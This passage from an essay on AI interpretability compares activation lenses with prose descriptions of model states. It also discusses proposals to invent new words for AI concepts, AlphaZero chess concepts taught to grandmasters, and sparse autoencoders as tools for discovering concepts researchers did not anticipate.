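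Prose descriptions don't have this limit, and a small comparison suggests that the limit matters. An automated investigator judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts, using either the lens or the descriptions. The two tools did about equally well on four transcripts, but the lens did worse on the other two. In one of those, the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model thought the user was Russian before the message mentioned vodka, while the lens didn't show this that early. However, the correct answers came from the earlier study of the descriptions, which gave the descriptions an advantage.

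### Concepts that have no word

Both methods describe a model's state in existing words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that these won't be enough. They see understanding AI as a problem of communication between two parties who each have concepts the other lacks, and they propose inventing words for those concepts. A good new word should be general enough to reuse in many contexts and specific enough to convey something precise.

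Researchers have taught language models new words, including one that let a user control the length of the model's answers and another that made its answers more varied. These experiments show that a new word can be tied to something a model does. They are weaker evidence that people lack the concepts, since "a longer answer" and "more varied answers" are ordinary English.

Chess offers a better test because AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned only by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its activations for directions that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They kept only concepts that helped a weaker version of the program choose the right moves in new positions and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

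Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions of the same kinds. All four improved. Four players are too few to measure the benefit precisely, and some of the gain may have come from practice. But they learned from examples of play, not from definitions in words, so a concept may be teachable before anyone can name it.

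A third position concerns concepts that people could name but would not think of. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues try to explain why dictionaries do badly in some studies and well in others. Dictionaries tend to do worse than other methods when the researcher knows the concept in advance. On 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers using dictionary features did no better than those using the raw activations. Asking a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge works better than amplifying a feature for it.

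Dictionaries do better when the researcher is trying to discover the concept, for example when asking which properties of a headline attract readers. Peng and colleagues point out that mistakes also do less harm in this kind of work. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests attract more readers, a researcher can mark which headlines mention protests and test the idea without using the feature again. Someone who relies on the feature to detect protests has no such check.

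Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have specified it beforehand, though it may be familiar once somebody points it out. In the last step of their method, a language model describes each feature in words, so the method would probably miss the concepts that Hewitt and colleagues have in mind or give them misleading ordinary names.

The Base64 feature that seemed random until researchers decoded its strings fits this meaning of "unknown" well. Nobody was looking for it, but it can be described in existing words as "Base64 that encodes plain text." Someone who learns which characters can start a group of four could also pick out many of these strings by eye.

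The features that researchers can explain will nearly always be of this kind. The chess study suggests how to look for the others. Researchers could show people strings that do and don't activate a puzzling feature, then ask them to sort new ones. If people learned to sort the strings reliably but couldn't state the rule, the feature would match a concept that they can learn but can't yet put into words.
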